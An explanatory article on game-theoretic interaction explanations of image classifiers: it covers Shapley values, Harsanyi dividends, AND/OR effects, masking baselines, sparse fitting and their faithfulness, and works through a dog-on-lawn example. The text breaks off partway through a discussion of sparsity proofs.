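# Explaining image classifier decisions by interactions between image regions, and whether people can check the explanations

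## What is an interaction between image regions, and why do importance maps miss it?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and scores each class on a fixed list, such as dog, duck and fire engine. Computing one score takes millions of operations, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from them, so researchers in explainable AI look for shorter descriptions. One kind lists groups of image regions that change the score only in combination, with the size of each change. Such a joint effect, which is not the sum of the effects of smaller groups, is called an interaction.

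The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide a reward they have earned together. Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953, and John Harsanyi published the Harsanyi dividend in 1963. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has done much to apply both ideas to neural networks. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) counts more than fifteen papers by the group in three years. Some papers on explanation use "interaction" in a different sense, to mean a user editing an image or operating a tool.

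### Scores, regions and masks

Any explanation of this kind starts from a single number, the classifier's score for a class. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, use the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the class. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and 97% has log odds of about 3.5. Effects that add up on one scale need not add up on another. For example, two regions that each raise the log odds by 1 take the probability from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, so the second region seems to have a smaller effect on the probability scale.

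The experimenter then divides the image into regions, which can be single pixels, square patches, or superpixels (irregular clusters of similar neighbouring pixels). To measure a region's effect, the experimenter hides it and runs the classifier again. An image with some regions kept and the rest hidden is called a masked state, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. With n regions there are 2ⁿ masked states, so three regions give 8 and ten give 1,024.

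An image has a number at every pixel, so hiding a region means replacing its values. The replacement, called the baseline value, stands for "no information". Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, paint hidden regions mid-grey. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, use the average value over all samples. Zhang, Ren and Lou leave the pixels unchanged and use a fixed vector to replace the patch's features in the grid that the network's early layers compute.

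In an invented example, three regions cover a photograph of a dog on a lawn: the dog's head H, its body B and the grass G. The classifier's scores for "dog", measured relative to its score for the fully masked image, are as follows.

| Visible regions | none | H | B | G | HB | HG | BG | HBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score v | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

### What an importance map reports

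The usual explanation of an image classifier is an importance map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. It assigns one number to each pixel or region and shows the numbers as colours laid over the picture. Methods differ in how they get the numbers. The one with the clearest definition is the Shapley value, a region's average marginal contribution. Start from the fully masked image, uncover the regions one at a time in random order, and note how much the score changes when the region of interest appears. The average of that change over all orders is the region's Shapley value:

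φ(i) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of regions in S, and the factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the regions of S appear before region i.

Three regions can be added in six orders. The grass comes first in two of them and adds 0.2 each time. In one order it follows the head alone and adds 0.2 (1.2 − 1.0). In another it follows the body alone and adds 1.0 (1.5 − 0.5). In the remaining two it comes last and adds 1.0 each time (3.5 − 2.5). The average for the grass is 3.6/6, or 0.6. The same procedure gives 1.5 for the head and 1.4 for the body. The three values must sum to 3.5, the total for all three regions together. This property is called efficiency, and *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* lists it among those that only the Shapley value satisfies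 together.

The grass adds 0.2 when the body is hidden and 1.0 when the body is visible, so it never adds the average, 0.6. A second classifier could have an identical importance map if its head added 1.5, its body 1.4 and its grass 0.6, whatever else was visible. But with only the head and the grass visible, the first classifier gives 1.2 and the second gives 2.1, a difference nobody could predict from the maps.

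How often this matters in practice is harder to establish. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared each feature's effect on its own with its effect when the others were present, and labelled the feature accordingly, for instance as amplified by the others or made redundant by them. Between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley-based scores got different labels. The same ambiguity applies to photographs because it follows from the averaging, but the percentages do not carry over, since the data were tables and the labels depend on thresholds that the user sets.

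In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) took a photograph of a duck on the sea and uncovered patches in order of importance until the classifier recognised the duck. Shapley values and two other common importance maps selected only patches of the duck. A procedure that took joint effects into account also selected patches of sea, and reached a high score with fewer patches. Over a set of ImageNet photographs, accuracy reached 90% with 4% of the patches visible when this procedure chose them, and with 25% visible when Shapley values did. The comparison somewhat favours the new procedure, because at each step it adds whichever patch raises the score most, and the test rewards exactly that. But the sea patches did help the network, and the importance maps left them out.

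### Measuring the joint effect

Two regions act additively when showing both raises the score by the sum of what each adds alone. An interaction is a departure from this, and for a pair it takes four runs of the classifier:

I(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The last term adds back the score of the fully masked image, because each single score already includes it and subtracting both removes it once too often. For the body and the grass, the result is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. For the head and the grass, it is zero because their effects add up.

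Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, give the general form of the idea. A function contains an interaction over a group of features if nobody can write it as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the group. That settles whether a joint effect exists. Its size comes from the Harsanyi dividend, which extends the pairwise formula to groups of any size:

I(S) = Σ over all L contained in S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L)

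The interaction of a group of regions is the score of the whole group, minus the scores of all groups one region smaller, plus the scores of those two regions smaller, and so on with alternating signs down to the fully masked image. It measures the part of the score that no smaller group accounts for. For all three regions together, it is 3.5 − (2.5 + 1.2 + 1.5) + (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2) − 0 = 0. The dog photograph has no three-way effect, even though all three regions matter.

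| Group | H | B | G | HB | HG | BG | HBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect I | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The effects sum to 3.5, the score of the full image. The score of any other masked state is the sum of the effects whose regions are all visible. When only the head and body are visible, for example, the score is 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 2.5. Mathematicians call this decomposition the Möbius transform. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) recommends interactions because individual Shapley values do not show synergy or redundancy, as the duck example illustrates.

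A group's order is the number of regions in it, so HB and BG have order two. Single regions have order one, and the literature often calls their effects first-order interactions, even though each involves only one region. Each dividend behaves like a logical AND. For example, the 0.8 for body and grass is added to the score only if both are visible. Some effects are more naturally described as an OR, where any one region of the group is enough, and a full extraction method has to handle both kinds.

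A Shapley value divides the dividend of each joint effect equally among the regions involved, a result that Ren, Gao and colleagues use to link the two measures. The grass gets its own 0.2 plus half of the 0.8 it shares with the body, for a total of 0.6. Two thirds of the grass's importance therefore comes from its pairing with the body. The other half of the shared 0.8 is included in the body's 1.4, and anyone looking at the map would credit it to the dog.

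Interactions can also be negative, usually because the two parts provide overlapping information. Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which the reward is the sum of the distinct numbers in a set, so {2, 2, 1} earns 3. Each 2 is worth 2 alone, but the pair is worth only 2, so the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. Two wheels of the same car in a photograph might have a negative interaction if both gave the network the same information.

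### What the numbers depend on

All of these figures depend on the network, on how the experimenter divides the image into regions, and on what replaces any removed regions.

On the first point, Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that changing the units of an explanation changes the explanation itself, and that superpixels may split one structure or merge several. In the dog example, if we merge the head and body into one region, the interaction of 0.8 with the grass remains, but it is now between the grass and the whole dog. If a superpixel instead crosses the dog's outline and joins the body to the grass, that region scores 1.5 on its own and its interaction with the head is 3.5 − 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.0. The list then no longer shows an interaction between the dog and the grass.

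The baseline value causes more trouble. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the function x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either number alone to 1 leaves the product at 0, and the Shapley values are ½ and ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1 under integrated gradients, a method that adds up the function's slope along a path from the baseline to the input. The function and its output haven't changed. The interaction also falls from 1 to 0, because the first number now equals its baseline and hiding it changes nothing.

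A poor baseline can also create interactions. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) work through the function (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the point (3, 4). With the baseline (2, 3), where each factor is zero, the only effect is a joint effect of 1. With the baseline (1, 1), the same function yields a constant of 2, single effects of −4 and −3, and a joint effect of 6. These still sum to 1, but the Shapley values change from ½ each to −1 and 0. Something similar happens in a photograph when blurring leaves a bird's forehead partly recognisable. Part of the joint effect of the forehead, eyes and beak remains after masking, and it is attributed to the eyes and beak.

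The same paper reports how much of the original effects each baseline left in place, plus any new effects it introduced, relative to the original effects. Lower is better. On the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, zeros scored 0.66, blurring 0.73 and average values 0.80, while baseline values learned for the purpose scored 0.12. On handwritten digits, average values did much better, at 0.30, and zeros much worse, at 1.17. The 0.12 calls for some caution because the measure and the winning method come from the same paper. The more useful result is that the ordinary baselines did poorly and their ranking changed with the dataset.

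This happens because most training sets contain nothing like a photograph with grey or black patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as a tumour. When irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, the network's answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The errors consistently favour that class, so averaging over more masked states will not remove them. They also carry over directly into the interactions. If greying out the lawn lowered the score of head and body from 2.5 to 2.2, their interaction would drop from 1.0 to 0.7, and a spurious three-way effect of 0.3 would appear.

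Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process an image as a set of separate patches, and an experimenter can drop patches from the set without painting anything over them. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), transformers still classified the image correctly after patches were dropped, while ResNet-50, a widely used network of the older convolutional type, misclassified the painted-over versions. Using a transformer is not enough if the pixels are still painted over. The network that missed the tumour was also a vision transformer, and it was given an image with blacked-out pixels.

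If the regions and the baseline are sensible, the list for the dog photograph contains an effect of 0.8 for the interaction between the dog's body and the grass. One question is whether the list describes the network. Zhang and colleagues concede that an explanation by interactions is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Another question is whether a person can tell if the inferences on the list are reliable, for instance whether the network should be relying on a lawn at all. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that interactions match human concepts exactly. They point out that a small ball and a large ball are equally easy for a person to grasp, but the large one covers many more pixels and so counts as a far more complex interaction for the network.

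## How is one decision turned into a list of interactions?

In the dog example, the eight scores were given. For a real photograph, the experimenter has to produce the scores and then find effects that account for them. Zhang's group chooses n regions of the image, runs the network on all 2ⁿ masked states, converts each output to the log odds of the true class, and fits a set of AND and OR effects to the results. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) explains how AND and OR effects are combined. It is a short technical note that summarises part of a study of a network that plays the board game Go.

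### From one photograph to 1,024 scores

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues applied the method to four convolutional networks (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet), using one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They masked features instead of pixels, so their regions were blocks of the feature map, an early-layer grid in which each position has a list of numbers describing nearby colours and edges. They trimmed a few outer rows and columns so that the grid would divide evenly, then cut the rest into 5 by 5 blocks. In a standard 224 by 224 pixel photograph, each block covers a square about 40 pixels wide.

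The regions are the ten blocks with the highest average activation, where activations are the numbers in the feature map. Overwriting a block with the fixed vector does not hide it completely, because positions just outside the block also carry some information about the pixels inside it.

The other fifteen blocks stay visible in every masked state, so even the "fully masked" image shows 60% of its blocks, and no effect on the list can involve any of those fifteen. This limitation matters most when somebody wants to know what the background contributes. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) accept it in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*. They write that such an explanation covers what the network does with the chosen regions and leaves out the rest of its reasoning about the image.

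The choice of regions matters, and there is no standard way to choose them. A block can be highly active because it contains sharp edges, whether or not those edges affect the class. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, used a 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 grid and took the ten patches with the highest integrated-gradients scores, which at least depend on the network's output. For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues manually marked eight small patches on the pen strokes.

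Each masked state then gets a score v, the log odds of the true class. If a network mistakes a wolf for a dog, the resulting list explains the score for "wolf". To explain why the network answered "dog", one has to repeat the calculation with the log odds of "dog", which the method allows because v can be any single number the network produces.

With ten regions, each photograph takes 1,024 runs, so the 1,000 photographs take about a million runs per network. Using all 25 blocks would take 33,554,432 runs for one photograph, which Zhang and colleagues call intractable. For a separate measurement that needed the whole grid, they merged neighbouring blocks into twelve pairs and left one block on its own, giving 13 regions and 8,192 runs. Chen and colleagues report an average of 27 seconds to explain one digit image for a pair of small networks. Li and colleagues report four to eight hours for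 their image experiments, with about 100 images per network. Every added region doubles the number of runs, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more regions.

### The logical model

The scores go into what Zhang and colleagues call a logical model, a formula that predicts the network's score on any masked state x′ from a list of effects:

h(x′) = b + Σ I_and(S) · and(S, x′) + Σ I_or(S) · or(S, x′)

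Both sums run over all groups of regions S. The factor and(S, x′) is 1 if every region in S is visible in x′, and or(S, x′) is 1 if at least one is; otherwise, each is 0. I_and(S) and I_or(S) are the sizes of the effects, and b is the score when all the chosen regions are hidden. As in the dog example, the predicted score is the sum of the effects whose condition holds.

Ten regions form 1,023 non-empty groups. Each group can have an AND effect and an OR effect, so the full model has 2,046 effects and one constant.

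### Why the full list matches every score

The full list of effects reproduces the network's score on every masked state, a property called universal matching. For AND effects alone, we can show this by calculating the effects of single regions first, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on. When we reach a group S, we already know the effects of all the smaller groups inside it, so exactly one value of I(S) makes the score predicted from the list equal v(S), the network's score when only S is visible. Later steps don't change that prediction, because every group calculated later contains a region that is hidden when only S is visible. Exactly one list of AND effects therefore matches every score.

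The alternating sum that defines the Harsanyi dividend gives the same list directly. We can check this by adding up the effects of all groups inside a set T and counting how often each score occurs. In the dog example with all three regions visible, the score of the grass alone, v(G), occurs in four effects. It has a plus sign in the effects of G and HBG and a minus sign in those of HG and BG, so it cancels.

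The same happens in general. Take a set L inside T, and suppose T has m more regions than L. The score v(L) occurs once for every group S that lies between the two, with a plus sign if S has an even number of extra regions and a minus sign if the number is odd. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k extra regions, so the total count is

C(m, 0) − C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) − … ± C(m, m) = (1 − 1)ᵐ

This is zero unless m = 0, which means L = T, so every score cancels except v(T). *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) states this result by calling the logical model the inverse of the Möbius transform.

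OR effects have a formula of their own, with N standing for the set of all regions:

I_or(S) = −Σ over all L contained in S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(N without L)

The OR effect of the regions in L is the same alternating sum as the AND effect, but taken over states in which those regions are hidden instead of visible, and with the sign reversed. An appendix to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves that an OR effect is an AND effect with "hidden" and "visible" swapped. This makes sense because "at least one of these regions is visible" is the opposite of "all of these regions are hidden".

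The same swap extends the proof to OR effects. If hiding a region is treated as the event, the AND result implies that the swapped effects of all groups, including the empty group, add up to v(none), the score with everything hidden. The swapped effects of the groups that lie entirely among a state's hidden regions add up to that state's score. The swapped effects of the remaining groups, which each have at least one visible region, therefore add up to v(none) minus the state's score. The formula reverses the sign, so the OR effects of these groups add up to the state's score minus v(none), as required.

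To combine AND and OR effects, the experimenter splits each score into two parts, describes one part by AND effects and the other by OR effects, and adds the two descriptions. The sum matches the original score exactly for any split.

The same formulas would match any 1,024 numbers perfectly, even random ones, because they turn 1,024 numbers into another 1,024 and back again. A perfect match by the full list is therefore no evidence about how the network works, and Chen and colleagues agree that universal matching does not by itself make the interactions faithful. The method becomes informative if a few dozen effects match nearly as well as the full list, and only measurements on real networks can show whether they do.

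### Two regions that carry the same information

Although AND effects can match everything, a second kind is added because regions can be redundant, as with the two wheels of a car mentioned earlier. Suppose the wheels are in regions A and C and either is enough for the classifier, so v(A) = v(C) = v(AC) = 1, and v(none) = 0. Both kinds of effect can describe this.

| Group | A | C | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
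| AND effects only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR effects only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AND list is correct, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The −1 for the pair only corrects for counting the same evidence twice, but it is easy to misread as a conflict, as if the second wheel weakened the evidence from the first.

A real conflict can also produce an effect of −1. For example, a second classifier might have v(A) = 1, v(C) = 0 and v(AC) = 0, so that region C cancels the evidence in region A. Its AND effects are 1, 0 and −1. The pair has an effect of −1 in both classifiers, so a person has to look at the effects of the single regions, or at the scores themselves, to tell redundancy from conflict. The OR list avoids this problem for the two wheels because it has only one effect, of 1, which is added if either wheel is visible.

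The list of AND effects grows rapidly with the number of redundant regions. Three interchangeable wheels need seven AND effects, each +1 or −1. Ten interchangeable regions need all 1,023 possible AND effects, which one OR effect can replace.

Using only OR effects can also make the list longer than necessary. If two regions raise the score by 1 only when both are visible, one AND effect describes this, but it takes three OR effects: 1 for each region and −1 for the pair. A short description of a network that relies on both kinds of relationship therefore needs both kinds of effect. Chen and colleagues give the example of a function of five on-off inputs that can be described with three AND effects and one OR effect, but takes six effects if only AND is allowed.

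### Fitting the effects

Allowing both kinds of interaction means that ten regions provide 1,024 scores while the logical model has 2,047 numbers to determine, so infinitely many lists match the scores perfectly. Zhang's group picks the list with the smallest total of absolute effects. Statisticians use the same penalty, called the lasso, because it tends to make many values exactly zero.

The earlier of the group's two fitting procedures works through the split between the two kinds. Every masked state T gets an adjustable number g(T), and the experimenter divides its score as follows:

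v_and(T) = 0.5 · v(T) + g(T)

v_or(T) = 0.5 · v(T) − g(T)

The two parts add up to v(T) whatever g is. The AND formula turns the first part into AND effects, and the OR formula turns the second into OR effects. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, then adjusts all the g values to make the sum of the absolute effects as small as it can. For the two wheels, with the same g for the states A, C and AC, three choices of g give the following results.

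| g | AND effects of A, C, AC | OR effects of A, C, AC | Total of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

The procedure settles on the last row, the single OR effect.

The fit also includes a small noise term, which lets it change each score slightly before dividing it. Without this term, small irregularities in the network's output would show up as large effects among many regions, because the alternating sum amplifies errors. The effect of a group of k regions combines 2ᵏ scores, so if each score has an independent random error with variance σ², the effect has an error with variance 2ᵏσ². The typical error is therefore 1.4 times that of a score for a single region and 32 times for a group of ten. Li and Zhang suggested allowing changes of up to 5% of the difference between the full and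 the fully masked score. Chen and colleagues use 2%, as do Li and colleagues.

The version that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026 leaves out g and fits the effects directly. It minimises the same total of absolute effects under one condition, which has to hold for every masked state:

|h(x′) − v(x′)| ≤ ε, where ε = 0.02 × the mean of |v(x) − v(none)|

Here v(x) is the score of the unmasked image. Suppose the dog photograph's 3.5 were the average difference, so that ε was 0.07. If the full score had been 3.55 instead of 3.5, an exact calculation would give a three-way effect of 0.05 among head, body and grass. The direct fit can omit that effect because the resulting error of 0.05 is smaller than ε.

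The two procedures differ mainly in their tolerance. Li and Zhang had already pointed out that, for an exact match, fitting the effects and fitting the split are the same problem, since any list of AND and OR effects implies a split. The earlier procedure sets the tolerance separately for each photograph, while the new one bases it on an average over photographs. If the average difference is 5, every photograph gets a tolerance of 0.1. For a photograph whose ten regions raise the score by only 0.5, that is a fifth of the increase to be explained. Li and colleagues still used the earlier procedure in a paper published in September 2026.

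### Same scores, different lists

Sometimes more than one list has the smallest total. The simplest case is a group with only one region, where "all of the regions in this group are visible" and "at least one of them is visible" mean the same thing. The head's effect of 1.0 can therefore be listed as an AND effect, an OR effect, or 0.4 of one and 0.6 of the other. The split doesn't matter as long as the user adds the two together.

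Other ties change what the list appears to mean. When the full image is visible, every AND and OR effect counts, so the effects in any list that matches exactly add up to the full score minus v(none). Lists for the same photograph can therefore differ in their total of absolute effects only through their negative effects, each of which raises that total by twice its size. Minimising the total of absolute effects means keeping negative effects as small as possible, which is why the procedure replaces 1, 1 and −1 with a single OR effect for the two wheels. It also means that all exact lists without negative effects are tied.

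The dog photograph has such a tie.

| Effect | H | B | G | H and B | B and G | B or G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Second list | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

Both lists reproduce all eight scores with five effects that total 3.5. In the first, the grass adds 0.2 on its own, and the body and grass together add another 0.8. The second has no separate effect for the grass, but has an effect of 1.0 for the body and grass together and another of 0.2 if at least one of them is visible. Even two regions that act independently can look as if they interact. If each adds 1, an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of 1 for the pair describe the scores just as well, with the same total and number of effects.

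Chen and colleagues observed this kind of instability in practice. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and ran the earlier procedure twice on the same model and sentence with different random starting values for g. Among the 100 largest effects of each kind, the two runs shared 11% of the AND effects and 16% of the OR effects for the smaller version of BERT, and 18% and 21% for the larger version.

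These numbers are low. Ten words can form 1,023 groups, so two random selections of 100 would share about 10%. But the comparison may exaggerate the problem, because it gives the hundredth effect as much weight as the first, and many of the hundred may have been close to zero. The experiment used sentences, and Chen and colleagues do not report the same test for images.

The total of absolute effects is a convex function of g, so it has no separate local minima, although they describe the two results that way. Either the runs stopped before reaching the minimum, or they ended at different points where the total is equally low, as with the two lists for the dog. Li and Zhang usually start with g at zero, which makes the result repeatable, but the choice among tied lists is still arbitrary.

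The preference for a small total is an assumption. Chen and colleagues justify it by Occam's razor, arguing that people usually regard the simplest explanation as the most faithful. But a network is trained to give correct answers, and the training procedure does not check whether it reaches them in the simplest way. How simple an explanation is also depends on describing it in AND and OR effects, and on the chosen regions and baseline. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR effects are only one possible way to represent what a network has learned.

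To get more stable lists, Chen and colleagues fit the lists for two networks trained for the same task together. For each group of regions, the main penalty counts only the larger of the two networks' effects. If one network has a strong effect for a group, a strong effect in the other adds little to the penalty, so the two lists tend to share interactions. This narrows the choice of lists, but it adds a second assumption, that an effect found in both networks is more likely to be real.

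### Building the effects into the network

Everything above applies to an existing network. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) instead designed a network whose AND effects can be read off while it classifies the image, without masking.

Each unit in the network depends on a specific group of regions, called its receptive field. A unit in the first layer takes its inputs directly from some of the regions. A unit in a later layer takes its inputs from a few units in earlier layers, so its receptive field combines theirs. For instance, a unit connected to one unit for the eyes and another for the nose and mouth has all three in its receptive field. Every unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as in an ordinary network, but outputs zero if any input is zero. Because a masked region counts as zero, masking any region in a unit's receptive field makes the unit output zero.

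A unit therefore acts as an AND effect. The score for a class is a weighted sum of all the units, so the effect of a group S is simply the total contribution of the units whose receptive field is exactly S:

I(S) = Σ over all units u with receptive field S of (weight of u) × (output of u)

Dividing each effect equally among its regions gives the Shapley values. During training, the network learns which connections to keep, and these determine which groups it uses.

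For CIFAR-10, the network has ten blocks of layers, each with 16 by 16 positions, and all units at the same position in a block share one receptive field. The network can therefore use at most 2,560 groups, and one run gives the effects of all of them, whereas the masking method would need 2²⁵⁶ runs for 256 regions. To check the results, Chen and colleagues chose twelve positions at a time, calculated the Shapley values by running the network on every masked state, and found that the two methods agreed to within rounding error.

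The network classified 99.2% of handwritten digits and 89.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. ShapNet is an older design with the same aim. The version that gives exact Shapley values can combine only a few regions at a time, and it reached 20.5% on CIFAR-10. A deeper version reached 73.5% but does not give exact values.

HarsanyiNet has only AND units, so two interchangeable wheels would again get an effect of 1 each and −1 for the pair. Its effects also depend on the baseline, which the design fixes at zero. It cannot explain any other classifier, so a hospital that wants to understand the network it already uses would have to replace it with a newly trained HarsanyiNet or go back to masking ten regions at a time.

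## How faithful is a short list of interactions to the network?

The full list of effects is guaranteed to match every masked score exactly, but for ten regions it contains 2,046 effects, too many to read. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2023) made the empirical claim that a few interactions can mimic a trained network's scores on masked inputs almost as well as the full list.

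### How many effects a network needs

Zhang and colleagues counted the salient interactions in their four image networks, in language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and in PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional objects stored as clouds of points. They counted an interaction as salient if its absolute effect exceeded ε, the fitting tolerance of 2% of the average score difference. Each photograph or sentence had ten regions or phrases and therefore 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible effects, counting those of the empty group. The average number of salient effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the networks. Larger networks did not have noticeably more or fewer than smaller ones.

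These averages include the effects of single regions, and ten regions can have ten such effects. A network with about ten salient effects might therefore have hardly any joint effects. The counts also leave out all effects below the threshold, which could together be large. In principle, 1,900 effects, each 1% of the difference between the full and the fully masked score, could add up to nineteen times that difference.

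To check that the small effects do not matter, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 largest effects for each input, added a constant to correct the average error, and predicted the score of every masked state. They measured the fit with the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between each score and the average score for that input)

A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the list does no better than always predicting the average. The result was 0.997 ± 0.002 across the networks, so the typical error was about 5% of the standard deviation of the scores.

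Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fitting procedure favours short lists, but the procedure cannot make a short list fit arbitrary scores. If the 1,024 scores were random numbers, no set of 100 effects would come close to 0.997. So the scores of real networks have a simple structure that the list captures.

Still, for a network with 10.2 salient interactions on average, about 90 of the 100 effects are below the threshold, so the figure of 0.997 doesn't measure how well the salient ones would do alone. A list of 100 is short compared with 2,048, but it is still long for a person.

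R² also gives all 1,024 masking states equal weight, and only one of them is the unmasked photograph that the network classified. If the list were exact for every other state, its error on the unmasked photograph could be as large as 1.75 standard deviations of the scores and R² would still be 0.997. Nothing suggests that the errors are concentrated there, but anyone explaining the decision should check the error on the unmasked photograph separately.

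### How well would an additive model do?

An additive model gives each region one effect and has no interactions. For ten regions, it needs only ten effects and a constant, so it is the obvious baseline for a list of 100 interactions. The main article by Zhang and colleagues does not report how well such a model would fit.

The dog photograph shows why this matters. Its eight scores have an average of 1.3, and their squared differences from that average sum to 9.96. The additive model with the smallest squared error gives 1.5 to the head, 1.4 to the body and 0.6 to the grass, which are the Shapley values from the importance map. (The two agree here because the photograph has no interaction among more than two regions.)

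| Description of the dog photograph | Number of effects | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All five effects | 5 | 1 |
| Without the grass's own effect of 0.2 | 4 | 0.992 |
| Best additive model | 3 | 0.918 |
| Without the effect of 0.8 for body and grass | 4 | 0.904 |

Each row except the first includes a constant that corrects the average error. The additive model reaches an R² of 0.918 although pairs of regions contribute 1.8 of the full score of 3.5, so a person who saw only the R² might conclude that interactions hardly matter. In the last row, R² is still 0.904 although the list omits the only joint effect between the dog and the lawn.

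An R² of 0.997 is therefore hard to interpret without the R² of an additive model on the same images. If the additive model reached 0.92, adding interactions would remove about 96% of the remaining squared error. If it reached 0.99, they would remove 70% of a very small error, and the additive model would already describe most of the network's behaviour on masked images. Interactions could still be important for particular photographs, because R² combines the squared errors of all the images, and those whose scores vary most have the most influence.

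### Why a short list might be enough

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the short lists. It starts from v̄(k), the average score over all masked states with k visible regions. For the dog photograph, v̄(0) is 0, v̄(1) is 0.57, v̄(2) is 1.73 and v̄(3) is 3.5.

The argument needs two conditions. Monotonicity requires v̄(k) to rise as k rises, so that the network becomes more confident, on average, as more of the image is visible. Smoothness limits how abruptly the rise can speed up or slow down:

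|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

Here n is the number of regions, C is a constant, and the scores are rescaled so that the full score is no more than about 1. The left side is the difference between two successive increases. In the dog photograph, the average rises by 0.57, then 1.17, then 1.77, so each increase is 0.6 larger than the last. Dividing 0.6 by the full score of 3.5 rescales it to 0.17, so the condition holds for any C of at least 0.51.

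These averages depend only on the total effect of each order, not on how that total is divided among individual interactions. In the dog photograph, the effects of the single regions total 1.7 and those of the pairs total 1.8. When two of the three regions are visible, each single region is visible in two thirds of the states and each pair in one third, so v̄(2) = 1.7 × 2/3 + 1.8 × 1/3 = 1.73.

From the averages, Zhang and colleagues calculate M, the smallest sum of absolute order totals that reproduces every average to within ε. AND and OR effects have separate totals. Averages that rise smoothly tend to keep M small, while averages that jump up and down need large positive totals for some orders and large negative ones for others. The bound on the number of salient interactions is

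U = M / (η × ε)

The reasoning behind it is short. Every salient interaction has an absolute effect above ε, so their number cannot exceed the sum of all absolute effects divided by ε. But M concerns order totals, in which positive and negative effects cancel. The factor η corrects for this:

η = (sum of the absolute order totals) / (sum of the absolute effects)

η is 1 when no effects cancel. If the only effects were +5 and −3, both of the same order, they would total 2, their absolute values would sum to 8, and η would be 0.25. If the effects cancel completely, η is 0 and the bound is infinite.

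The average η was 0.247 for the image networks and 0.376 for the language models, so the image networks had more cancellation. The value of η was above 0.1 for 86.9% of the photographs and 96.6% of the sentences. For the remaining photographs, about one in eight, the bound is at least ten times what it would be without cancellation.

If a photograph has no negative effects, its effects add up to the difference between the full and the fully masked score, so at most fifty of them can each exceed 2% of that difference. This holds for any network, whether or not its averages are smooth. M cannot be much smaller than the same difference, so the bound is at least roughly 200 when η is 0.247 and 500 when η is 0.1. The networks had fewer than 80 salient interactions on average, which is far below the bound, so something other than the two conditions must be responsible for part of the sparsity.

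The theory also leaves its most important quantity, η, unexplained. Zhang and colleagues do not derive η from the two conditions. They measure it using the sum of all the absolute effects, which already limits the number of salient ones. The conditions alone cannot limit that number. Suppose a network's score is the number of visible regions, and we add 22 pair effects of +1 and 22 of −1. The pairs cancel, so all the averages stay the same, but the list now has 44 more large effects.

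An earlier proof by Ren and colleagues, published in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024, used three conditions. Monotonicity was already one of them. Another stated that groups larger than some size M have no effect (this M is unrelated to the one in the newer bound). The remaining condition limited how quickly the average score could fall as regions disappeared:

v̄(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ × v̄(m), for every m′ below m

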